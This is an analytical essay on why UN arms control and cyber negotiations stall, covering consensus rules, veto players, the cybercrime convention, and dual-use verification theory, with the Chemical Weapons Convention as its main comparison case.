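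The Global Mechanism's first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. Russia did not oppose her but objected to the procedure for approving her candidacy in advance, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Iran and Russia also asked for changes to the agenda, and the session closed without agreement on it or on who would lead the thematic groups. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warned that the Mechanism could stall if states treated consensus as unanimity.

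López found a solution for the agenda in time for the first plenary, from 20 to 24 July, where governments resumed an old argument. NAMIB, a Russian information security association, reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Russia called for legally binding agreements. The European Union wanted to focus on carrying out the existing norms. The thematic groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026.

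Because the Mechanism is permanent, no state can end it by refusing to renew its mandate. But permanence has not prevented deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament. It also removes some of the pressure that helped the Mechanism's predecessor reach agreement, since neither side now has to worry about what will replace it.

### What made agreement possible?

Cyber talks reached agreements largely because the texts required little of states. The norms are voluntary and draw heavily on existing commitments, and no inspector checks whether states follow them. The 2017 group failed when it tried to go further. The 2019 principles on autonomous weapons and the 2007 guidelines on space debris were similarly undemanding and also passed by consensus.

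But voluntary rules do not guarantee agreement. The 2022–2023 working group on space threats also discussed them, and Russia refused to accept any report. Small membership does not explain the cyber group's success either, since it was far larger than the expert group that failed in 2017. Gafoor's chairing clearly helped, but Markoff also credited the failed group's chair with "extraordinary efforts".

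Dissociation contributed less to agreement than its prominence in 2025 suggests. The American objections that year concerned gender and development goals, which were side issues in a report on cyber security. A case in July 2023 was closer to the main dispute. Eleven states, including China, Iran and Russia, complained that the group's second annual report contained language on human rights and humanitarian law. Ebo and Prizeman quote them as reserving the right to "interpret or reject" provisions that contradicted their national principles. The report passed, but its legal language committed these states to very little.

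Dissociation would not have saved the 2017 report, because the United States objected to words that were missing.

The contest over the forum helps explain why Russia blocked the space group but not the cyber group. Western states had sponsored the space group. Russia had started the UN's cyber talks and proposed both cyber working groups, so failure there would have discredited a forum it wanted to keep. Russia also knew that 156 states had voted for the French alternative, and Western states had seen Russia win majorities in 2018, 2020 and 2022. A veto in the cyber group would probably have sent both sides back to the General Assembly to set up competing bodies.

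Russia faced no such threat over autonomous weapons, because the treaty's supporters had used their majority in the Assembly to send the subject back to the CCW.

Because of this rivalry, states agreed mainly on where to talk. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's volume describes the 2025 result as "architecture-first", meaning that states settled the structure of the new body and left its priorities open. The merger of the two space working groups had a similar result.

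### Do states keep the norms?

No UN body checks whether states follow the norms. The working group did not reach consensus on proposals for a detailed review of what each country has done or for a mechanism to establish who carried out an attack. The evidence therefore comes mostly from individual attacks and the governments that investigate them.

Compliance with the norms has not been encouraging. In December 2015, five months after the norms appeared, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, although Russia's expert had agreed to the norm on critical infrastructure. The United States, Britain and the European Union also blamed Russia for the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, judges that technology and great-power rivalry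 have outpaced efforts to agree on norms.

These cases show that the norms have not prevented serious attacks, but nobody outside governments can count the attacks that governments decided against. The infrastructure norm was easy to accept because it covers a state's attack only if the attack is "contrary to its obligations under international law". That wording also makes it hard to prove that a state has broken the norm. Ukraine's army used Viasat, so Russia could argue that the network was a legitimate military target and that the attack did not violate international law.

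The norms give governments a shared standard to cite when they accuse one another. That may make a cyberattack more politically damaging for the attacker, but the attacks on Ukraine suggest that this won't deter a state at war or close to it.

### The Cybercrime Convention

Governments negotiated another cyber agreement, a treaty on cybercrime, under a different rule. The General Assembly voted to draft it in 2019, on a Russian proposal and over Western opposition. The drafting committee sought consensus but could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Western governments took part in the drafting despite their opposition. They could not block a treaty alone under this rule, so staying away would have left its content to others.

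The committee made its second attempt to finish the treaty in July and August 2024. Near the end, Iran called votes to delete several provisions, including a clause saying that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime* reports that 102 states voted to keep the clause and 23, including Russia and India, voted to remove it. Digital Watch recorded that all Iran's other proposals also failed. The committee then approved the treaty. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have blocked the treaty unless the provisions were deleted.

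The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024. Seventy-two countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. The United States did not sign, and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. The treaty needs 40 parties to enter into force. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported that Viet Nam became the third country to ratify it in April 2026.

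The vote protected the human rights clause but did not satisfy the treaty's critics. The convention requires countries to help one another collect electronic evidence, including evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, criticising the government is such a crime. A state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but the treaty does not require it to.

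*The Final Call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports widespread worry that authoritarian governments will use the treaty to obtain data for political repression. The digital rights group EFF urged states to vote against it. Russia complained that the text was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards", but by July 2025 it was calling on every country to sign.

The comparison with the working groups is imperfect because the convention deals mainly with criminals, whom every government wants to catch, while the groups' norms concern what governments do to one another. A vote on self-defence or countermeasures in 2017 might have produced a clearer report, but Russia and China would probably have ignored it.

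## Which procedural features let a few states stop the work?

All four sets of talks made decisions by consensus, but they stopped at different points, and some recovered within months while others never did. Smaller rules about agendas, mandates, drafting and deadlines explain part of the difference. Each of the seven features below contributed to at least one stoppage, but each was also present in talks that continued or reached agreement.

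| Feature | Contributed to a stop | Present without one |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus on agendas and procedure | CCW meetings in 2022, 2024 and 2026; BWC annual meetings since 2022 | Cyber working group of 2021–2025, which kept meeting without an agreed programme of work |
| Mandates that states must renew by consensus | CD group on fissile material, 1998 | CCW expert group, renewed in 2021 and 2023 |
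| Packages that tie subjects together | CD programme of work, 2009 | BWC review conference, 2022, which paired scientific advice with cooperation |
| No voting fallback, or one that states never use | CCW review conference, 2026 (none); BWC review conference, 2001 (unused) | CCW protocols of 1995 and 2003 (none); space debris guidelines, 2007 (unused) |
| Line-by-line drafting by all delegations | BWC inspection talks, 1995–2001 | CCW expert group's report, September 2026 |
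| Fixed deadlines | Space working group, 2023; BWC working group, 2025 | Cyber working group, July 2025 |
| Chairs with little power | CD, with six presidents a year | Cyber working group, whose chair could not overrule an objection |

### Agendas, mandates and packages

A state takes the least political risk when it objects at the start of a meeting. If it blocks a finished treaty, other governments will ask why it opposes the treaty, but a dispute over an agenda can look like routine procedure. Many international bodies let a majority settle such disputes, but the CCW does not, as Løvold notes.

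Disputes over procedure can be very small. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, describes delegates debating for hours whether to include the document number of a past report. In 2021 Russia refused to set aside even one day for incendiary weapons. A year later it limited the expert group on autonomous weapons to ten days of meetings, when most governments wanted twenty. Acheson, who campaigns for disarmament, puts most of the blame on Russia but adds that the United States and Pakistan have used consensus the same way in the Conference on Disarmament.

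Disarmament Insight's *Conference on Disarmament* (2017) collects posts by Tim Caughley, a former New Zealand disarmament ambassador. He argues that a decision about what to discuss can hardly threaten a country's security, so no member should block one. This argument is convincing for speaking slots and meeting days but weaker for mandates, which can settle much of the outcome in advance. For example, a mandate to ban only the future production of fissile material would have favoured India over Pakistan. Caughley doubts that the conference's members could separate procedure from substance on subjects like these.

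The need to renew a mandate favours the side that minds least if the work ends. A temporary group ends when its parent body fails to agree on renewal, so its supporters have to make concessions to keep it. The majority in the CCW accepted a weaker mandate in November 2026 for this reason. By contrast, the General Assembly voted to give the 2021 to 2025 cyber group a five-year mandate, so no state could end it early by withholding consent.

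Packages, which combine several mandates in a single decision, did the most to stall the Conference on Disarmament (CD). By February 2013 its members had considered a dozen draft programmes of work since the test ban talks, and Caughley writes that an overwhelming number of members supported each one. Each of the last nine drafts would have set up at least three groups and defined their mandates in a single decision, although the CD's rules never required this.

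Separate decisions might not have helped, however, because Caughley believed that each of the four main subjects had at least one opponent. The packages meant that no state had to declare its opposition formally. Packages can also make agreement possible, as they did for the BWC's parties in 2022. A package works when a state that dislikes one part wants another part enough to accept both. In 2009 Pakistan wanted talks on space, but not enough to accept a ban on fissile material.

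### Votes, deadlines and chairs

A voting fallback can change how states bargain even if nobody calls a vote. In Caughley's words, "the possibility of voting, however remote, concentrates the minds". A state with few allies knows the others can go ahead without it, so it does better to trade its objection for a change in the text while it still can. The BWC's two-thirds rule seems to have had little such effect, presumably because nobody expects the parties to use it.

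The fallback may also keep important states away. The United States wanted consensus at the Arms Trade Treaty conference largely so that it could block a treaty it disliked, and Caughley wonders whether the country would have come under a voting rule. It later voted for the treaty in the General Assembly.

When all delegations draft the text together, any one of them can put brackets around any sentence. If the chair writes the draft, delegates have to argue for changes. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the CCW expert group, tried to limit those changes in its final year. He planned to skip the general debate, take the text one box at a time and discourage new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The group adopted its report, but only after late deletions.

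Deadlines put pressure on whoever needs a decision. On the evening of 20 November 2026, The Straits Times reported that the autonomous weapons talks were running into overtime with Russia and others "dragging their feet". Most of the majority's concessions came in the next few hours. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the result was better than nothing, which was true for them but did not persuade Russia. In the cyber group, the deadline put pressure on both camps because each feared what the other might set up to replace the group. Talks without a deadline can drift, as the Conference on Disarmament has for thirty years.

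The presidency of the CD changes hands every four working weeks. In the fifteen years to August 2013, 90 presidents looked for a workable programme of work. According to Digital Watch, the chair of the UN's new cyber forum serves for two years. That leaves time to finish a round of consultations, but a longer term does not let a chair overrule anyone. Tibor Tóth led the BWC inspection talks for more than six years and wrote his own compromise text, but the talks still collapsed.

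States can dispute even a chair's small powers. Russia proposed that a complaint from any party should end the observers' speaking time. Germany and other EU members objected that this would "upend the powers" of the president.

### Does a larger membership make agreement less likely?

Every additional member of a consensus body is another possible objector. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the probability that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 0.28. For the 65 members of the CD, it would be 0.99^65, or about 0.52. Under the same assumptions, a two-thirds vote would be practically certain to pass.

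The odds get worse if states also need consensus on the agenda, the mandate and the report. The probability that 128 states would reach consensus on all four decisions, if the decisions were independent, is 0.28^4, or about 0.006.

The record does not fit this model. The model predicts that the CD should agree more often than the CCW, and that the cyber working group, open to all 193 UN members, should rarely agree. The group's predicted chance of adopting a single report is about 0.14, and its chance of adopting four in a row, as it did, is one in 2,300. The 25 cyber experts who failed to agree on a report in 2017 had a predicted chance of 0.78 of agreeing.

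Governments consult their allies and regional groups, so they tend to object together or not at all, and it is a mistake to treat their decisions as independent. If the CCW's 128 parties decided as ten blocs, each with a 99 per cent chance of accepting, the probability of consensus would be about 0.90.

Governments also differ in how willing they are to accept a text. If 127 parties are certain to accept it and one has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the average chance of acceptance is above 99 per cent, but the probability of consensus is 5 per cent. This is much closer to the real situation for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although more than one state is reluctant.

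The text is also fixed in the model, whereas chairs rewrite a draft until the objections stop. This makes agreement more likely than calculated, but the agreed text contains less. A government with no strong view of a text can also threaten to object to gain something elsewhere. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, warns that the power to withhold agreement "can generate disproportionate leverage".

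### Veto players and the price of unanimity

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Every member of a consensus body is therefore a veto player. Tsebelis argues that the distance between veto players' preferences can matter more than their number.

If possible rules on autonomous weapons are placed on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a complete ban), existing law might be at 2. A government will accept a new text only if the text is closer to its preferred position than existing law is. A government that prefers 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, but one that prefers 3 will accept only texts between 2 and 4. Under consensus, that one government can block anything above 4, even if the other 127 all prefer 6. If even one government is content with existing law, no stricter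 text can pass.

Russia and the United States say that existing law is sufficient, which puts them at or near 2 on the scale. On the last night of the November 2026 conference, the majority moved its proposals down the scale towards their position, until the proposals would have changed little in the law.

The scale also helps explain why skilled chairs succeed in some talks and fail in others. A chair can look for texts that everyone would accept and choose a good one. If none exists, skill will not help unless the chair can bring in another subject and arrange a trade.

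In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked when a group should want unanimity. They weighed the harm that a majority can do to those it outvotes against the time and effort of reaching a decision. The harm falls as the required majority grows and disappears when everyone must agree. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity, because each of the last holdouts can demand concessions in return for its consent. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

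Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports a veto over a treaty's adoption less strongly than a veto over a national law, because a treaty does not bind states that decline to join. Caughley makes a similar point about the Arms Trade Treaty, which Iran, North Korea and Syria could have declined to sign. But the comparison overlooks the possibility that the outvoted states own most of the weapons, which matters a great deal in disarmament.

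### One open objector and several silent ones

Under consensus, one objection blocks a text, so a second state that objected would only attract criticism. A government that dislikes a draft therefore has good reason to wait and see whether another will object first. Ten governments may oppose a text while only one says so, which creates what Ebo and Prizeman call an "impression of isolated opposition". Counting objections then understates the opposition.

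States in the CD can object without saying so publicly especially easily, because its presidents consult the regional groups in private and its annual reports record a lack of consensus but do not name the states that objected.

A recorded vote on the same text gives some idea of the hidden opposition. Three states objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013. When its supporters took it to the General Assembly a few days later, the same three voted against it and 23 others abstained. The abstentions show that more than three states had doubts about the treaty, though some of the 23 would probably have let it pass by consensus.

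The same is true of autonomous weapons. Four of the states that voted against negotiations in October 2026 belong to the CCW. Satisfying Russia alone would not have been enough for supporters of a treaty, because one of the other three might then have had to object openly.

### The protocols of 1995 and 2003

Consensus does not cause deadlock by itself, since the CCW's parties have made new law under it. They tightened the protocol on landmines in 1996 and adopted a new one, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Some critics come close to denying that the CCW has made new law. In a comment under Løvold's account of the November conference, a reader, Paul Hannon, wrote that the CCW had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995".

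The 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The parties adopted it at their first review conference, in Vienna, a few weeks after the US Defense Department announced that it would not use such weapons. Hardly any army had begun to depend on them, and the ban did not cover the lasers that armies already relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, although these can injure eyes too.

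The Vienna conference could not agree on landmines, which many armies held in large numbers. The parties needed further sessions to settle on the 1996 amendments, which still allowed anti-personnel mines. The consensus rule and the participants were the same for lasers and mines, so neither can explain why the talks succeeded on lasers but stalled on mines.

The 2003 protocol requires whoever controls the territory to clear munitions left after a war, and it requires armies to record which munitions they used and where. It bans no weapon and softens several duties with phrases such as "where feasible". The United States, Russia, China and India later joined it. Hannon's remark is fairer if "substance" means a ban on a weapon, but the protocol did create legal duties that the main military powers accepted.

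In *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making* (Borrie and Martin Randin, 2005), a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, the institute's director, Patricia Lewis, credits the outcome of the 2003 talks to the humanitarian perspective that international organisations, field workers and campaigners brought to them, though she thought the process was unlikely to be repeated. The volume also records that attempts to negotiate on anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions in the CCW had made no progress. Campaigners made humanitarian arguments about cluster munitions too, so those arguments were probably not enough when armies wanted to keep the weapon.

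The CCW has adopted no protocol since 2003. Its written rules do not seem to have changed, but its practice may have. Issar argues that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". If she is right, states that were nearly alone in objecting felt more obliged to give way in 1995 than they do now, although any of them could have blocked that year's laser protocol. This is hard to test because there is no record of the objections that governments chose not to raise.

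### Rule, interests or rivalry?

Researchers disagree about how much to blame the consensus rule. Lewis wrote that the CD was deadlocked because its rules and working methods gave members no way to resolve their differences over priorities. Caughley argues in Disarmament Insight that the rule is "not in itself the reason", since it worked satisfactorily in the past, and blames "clashing political wills". The two views are fairly close, because the members' interests created the differences and the rule allowed them to last for decades, when a majority could otherwise have chosen a subject and started work.

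Three causes need separating: the decision rule, opposed interests, and bad relations between major powers. They would leave different evidence behind.

To isolate the effect of the consensus rule, one would put the same text to the same states under consensus and then under a vote. The Arms Trade Treaty came very close to this experiment. States failed to adopt the text by consensus in March 2013 but adopted it by vote in April, so the consensus rule caused the March failure. The 163 votes for negotiations on autonomous weapons are slightly weaker evidence, because governments may vote more freely for a recommendation than for a decision that commits them to negotiate.

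If a state's interests are what cause the stalling, we would expect it to oppose the substance even where it has no veto. The United States and Russia did so on autonomous weapons in New York, and the United States also declined to endorse the voluntary text of the 2026 REAIM summit.

Rivalry should produce objections that start with a political crisis, spread across unrelated subjects, and concern who is speaking or who sponsored a text. Russia's disputes over observers fit this pattern well. They have disrupted meetings on conventional and biological weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the CCW, Russia aimed them mainly at the European Union.

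Rivalry only partly explains these disputes. The Conference on Disarmament stopped negotiating in the late 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were much better than they are now. The cyber group adopted its final report during the war in Ukraine. The United States and Russia oppose the same treaty on autonomous weapons despite their rivalry.

The November 2026 conference helps separate the second and third causes. Russia's quarrel with the EU held up the agenda, but delegates discussed the mandate anyway, and Russia still refused the word "negotiate". Better relations with the EU would have saved time but probably would not have produced a treaty mandate, because the objection to binding rules predated the quarrel and outlasted it.

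Opposed interests explain the collapse of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks in 2001 better than the consensus rule does, because most governments did not want to continue without the United States. The rule matters more in the current BWC working group, where Russia's objection in December 2024 stopped a plan that many other governments supported.

Space is the hardest case to judge because interests and rivalry would lead to the same objections. The United States and Russia have each blocked a group that the other side sponsored, but each side's proposals would also have restricted the other's forces more than its own. The present working group may provide better evidence because Brazil and Egypt, rather than one of the rival camps, led the effort to create it. If it cannot agree on recommendations by 2028, each side's desire to keep certain weapons will be a more convincing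 explanation than resentment of a rival's sponsorship.

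## Are dual-use technologies harder to agree on, whatever the rule?

The technology itself may cause deadlock, separately from decision rules, interests and rivalry. Drones, pathogens, satellites and software all have civilian uses, so governments may be unable to control the weapons without restricting or exposing much else. But almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and governments have still signed treaties on warships, missiles and nuclear material. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) therefore ask which dual-use technologies are hard to control, and why.

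### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets

Their theory rests on two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If the uses look alike, governments need more information to detect cheating, and they often have to send inspectors to get it.

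Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, determines what else an inspector might see. Someone checking that a civilian factory is not secretly making armed drones could also learn trade secrets about commercial models and find out how many military drones the country could build in a war. By contrast, an inspector at an enrichment plant learns very little about tanks or aircraft.

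| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Expected result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to agreement | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Nuclear material |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible with limited inspections or none | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Almost no agreement | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

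Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Governments there need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but inspectors would see too much.

To test the theory, they listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution. Some count as more than one case because they changed over time, as drones did when commercial models appeared, which brings the total to 29 cases. They scored each case on both properties and compared the scores with the agreements that governments reached or rejected. They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, and five are neutral.

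This record is less impressive than it looks, because the two middle rows of the table predict only "modest" prospects. Opposite outcomes therefore both count as strong support, as when governments accepted inspections of nuclear material but rejected a deal on early rockets. The dead zone gives a sharper prediction but has only five cases. One of these, biological weapons since 1953, produced a treaty, and for another, motor vehicles, the study records no attempt at an agreement. The study covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so it leaves out components such as semiconductors. It says that including such technologies would have overstated the effect of technology, because governments had little to gain from limiting them, but the same could be said of motor vehicles, which it does include. The main evidence therefore comes from cyber weapons, drones and space.

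The space case is the most persuasive. In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over both long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons. They signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979 but made little progress on anti-satellite weapons. By then military missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from civilian space rockets, but a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove this.

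The two governments and their rivalry were the same in both negotiations, and no third state could veto either. The governments may have wanted limits on missiles more. But in 1984 the Reagan administration gave Congress the reasons the theory predicts. It said that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

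### When no level of inspection works

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the conflict between detection and secrecy mathematically. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that gives them the same balance of power at a lower cost. Yet such deals are rare, and fear of cheating does not fully explain why. A state can let inspectors in to prove that it is complying, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help an attacker.

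In the model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Let *t* be the probability that monitoring detects a violation. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** *t* must be at least *t*<sub>min</sub>, the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile.
- **Security:** *t* must be no higher than *t*<sub>max</sub>. Above this level, the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

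If spies and satellites alone can reach *t*<sub>min</sub>, the states do not need inspectors. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if *t*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>. When *t*<sub>min</sub> is higher, any inspection strict enough to deter cheating reveals too much to be safe.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. It has no incentive to cheat if 20*t* ≥ 30(1 − *t*), so *t*<sub>min</sub> is 0.6. Suppose also that the deal is worth 25 to the monitoring state, while exploiting what its inspectors learn is worth 50*t*. The monitoring state will keep the deal only if 50*t* ≤ 25, so *t*<sub>max</sub> is 0.5, and no level of inspection can both deter cheating and preserve the deal. If the inspected state can cover its most sensitive equipment, reducing the value of the information to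 30*t*, *t*<sub>max</sub> rises to about 0.83. Any level between 0.6 and 0.83 would then meet both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. The naval treaties of the time avoided the problem because no country could build a battleship in secret. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

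Better procedures can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987.

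The two studies, which share an author, give different explanations for why missile talks failed in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian rockets had come to look different. The difference matters in practice because governments can invest in better sensors but have less control over how a technology develops.

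Other analysts think both studies start too late in the process. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to work out how to enforce one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that states with hostile aims will ever limit weapons they consider critical to those aims.

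Coe and Vaynman argue that even a hostile state would rather get what it wants without paying for an arms race. This assumes that its rival can offer something in return for restraint. In their model, states bargain over whatever they are disputing, but delegates in Geneva usually have authority to discuss only the weapon. They therefore cannot offer Russia a concession on European security in exchange for a protocol on drones.

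### Where the four subjects fall

Vaynman and Volpe place biology since 1953, cyber weapons since 1969, space since 1970 and drones since 2006 in the dead zone, and they expect military AI to join them. They do not score autonomous weapons separately, but drones are the closest match. Their theory fits the fact that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspections and that no treaty bans anti-satellite or cyber weapons.

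But if all four subjects belong to the same group, the theory cannot explain why the talks on them went so differently. Six of the eight UN cyber groups agreed on a report, while the Conference on Disarmament (CD) never opened negotiations on space. Vaynman and Volpe do not count the cyber norms as arms control because they are voluntary and unverified. They suggest that governments facing such technologies should regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, as the cyber norms and the pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests do. Other states can often observe the effects of an attack or a test without inspecting anything, but only after the harm has occurred.

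Biology fits less well because governments agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons entirely. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that the United States had already decided to give up its own, which it thought had little military value. It assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, so it did not insist on inspections. The assumption was wrong, but the treaty shows that states can agree on a technology in the dead zone if they do not expect cheating to matter much.

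For autonomous weapons, the theory may rest on the wrong distinction. Inspectors would have to tell a military drone that waits for an operator's approval before it strikes from one that does not. The two could be the same aircraft with different software, and a government could change the software after the inspectors left, so a treaty would be very hard to verify. But in November 2026, Russia objected to negotiating at all, before anyone had to design an inspection.

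### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample to both the technological and procedural explanations. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, covers chemicals that ordinary factories use, and has an inspection system. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated it by consensus and finished in 1992.

In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores. Military and civilian uses of both are hard to tell apart, the armed forces use the weapons narrowly, and the economy uses the technology widely. They attribute the different outcomes of the talks mainly to industry, which accepted inspections of chemical plants but opposed them in biotechnology. This is plausible, but it means the scores alone would not have predicted which talks would succeed.

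The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes and holds types and quantities consistent with those purposes. For example, manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The convention lets a printing company own it but bans governments from keeping it to make weapons.

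Inspectors use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to concentrate. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), explains that negotiators chose the chemicals by their toxicity, their history of use in war and their commercial value. Schedule 1 contains substances with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas that industry uses in large quantities. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but the general definition still makes it illegal as a weapon.

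Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. Under consensus, one objection would be enough. The inspected state may lock away data and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms raises *t*<sub>max</sub>.

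Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors, and their technology was mature enough that inspections would reveal few valuable secrets. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private plant, and other countries then held trials in their own industries, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Companies also helped negotiators write procedures to protect trade secrets.

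**Timing.** In 1984, the Soviet Union immediately dismissed an American draft of a chemical weapons treaty that included on-site inspections. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development* reports that Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran gave the talks new urgency. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal, and in June 1990 the two superpowers signed their own agreement to destroy chemical weapons. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's later argument that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms seem to fit this argument.

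The CD then moved quickly. Its mandate for 1992 called for final agreement that year (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). In June the German chair, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, presented a complete text with his own compromises on the unresolved issues. He revised it in August, and the 39 members agreed on the draft on 3 September.

### What the biological talks lacked

| Feature | Chemical talks | Biological talks, 1995–2001 |
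|---|---|---|
| Definition by purpose | In the convention | Already in the BWC |
| Lists to guide inspectors | Three schedules | Less useful, because organisms multiply |
| Inspections on request | Agreed | In the chair's draft, but disputed |
| Industry | Accepted inspections after trials | Biotechnology companies opposed them |
| Major powers | The superpowers settled important points first | The United States and Russia did not |

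The biological talks had the legal definition and a chair's text, but they lacked industry support and a prior understanding between Washington and Moscow. They also began after the political opening that had helped the chemical talks.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation. In July 1991, the United States co-sponsored a proposal for challenge inspections of chemical weapons, but that same year it refused to negotiate inspections for biological weapons. The government and its relations with Moscow were the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from the technology and the industry around it.

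Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that inspectors with enough access could detect any violation, which may not hold for biology. The American negotiator said in 2001 that even the most intrusive inspections would not give accurate information. If that was right, the states could not reach *t*<sub>min</sub> even if they had no secrets to protect. Supporters of the biological protocol would answer that inspections can deter a government without being certain to catch it, which would mean that *t*<sub>min</sub> is lower than the Americans thought.

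The chemical convention shows that states can agree on inspections of dual-use technology, but its enforcement record is mixed. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the Syrian civil war.

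Syria joined the convention in 2013. OPCW investigators later concluded there were reasonable grounds to blame its forces for several attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council responded with a decision on Syria's chemical weapons, which passed by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Any of the three opponents could have blocked it under a consensus rule. States negotiated the convention by consensus but gave the body that runs it the power to vote.

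### How much of the deadlock comes from the technology?

Technology explains the lack of inspections better than it explains why states refuse to start negotiating. Coe and Vaynman cite a ban on producing fissile material as a limit that would be comparatively easy to verify, because the reactors and processing plants are large and few. The Conference on Disarmament has failed to negotiate this ban since the 1990s. Pakistan objected mainly because the ban would leave India with larger stocks, and better inspections would not remove that objection.

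Vaynman and Volpe classify both explosives and lasers as widely used technologies whose military versions are easy to recognise. These two properties therefore cannot explain why the 1995 conference in Vienna banned blinding lasers but could not agree on landmines.

Technology probably matters more in biology than in the other three subjects. The United States did not support inspections for biology because verification was difficult, even when it wanted them for chemicals. In space, technology is a real obstacle, but it is also a convenient argument for governments that want to avoid limits on what they can do, as the American response to the Russian and Chinese draft treaty suggests.

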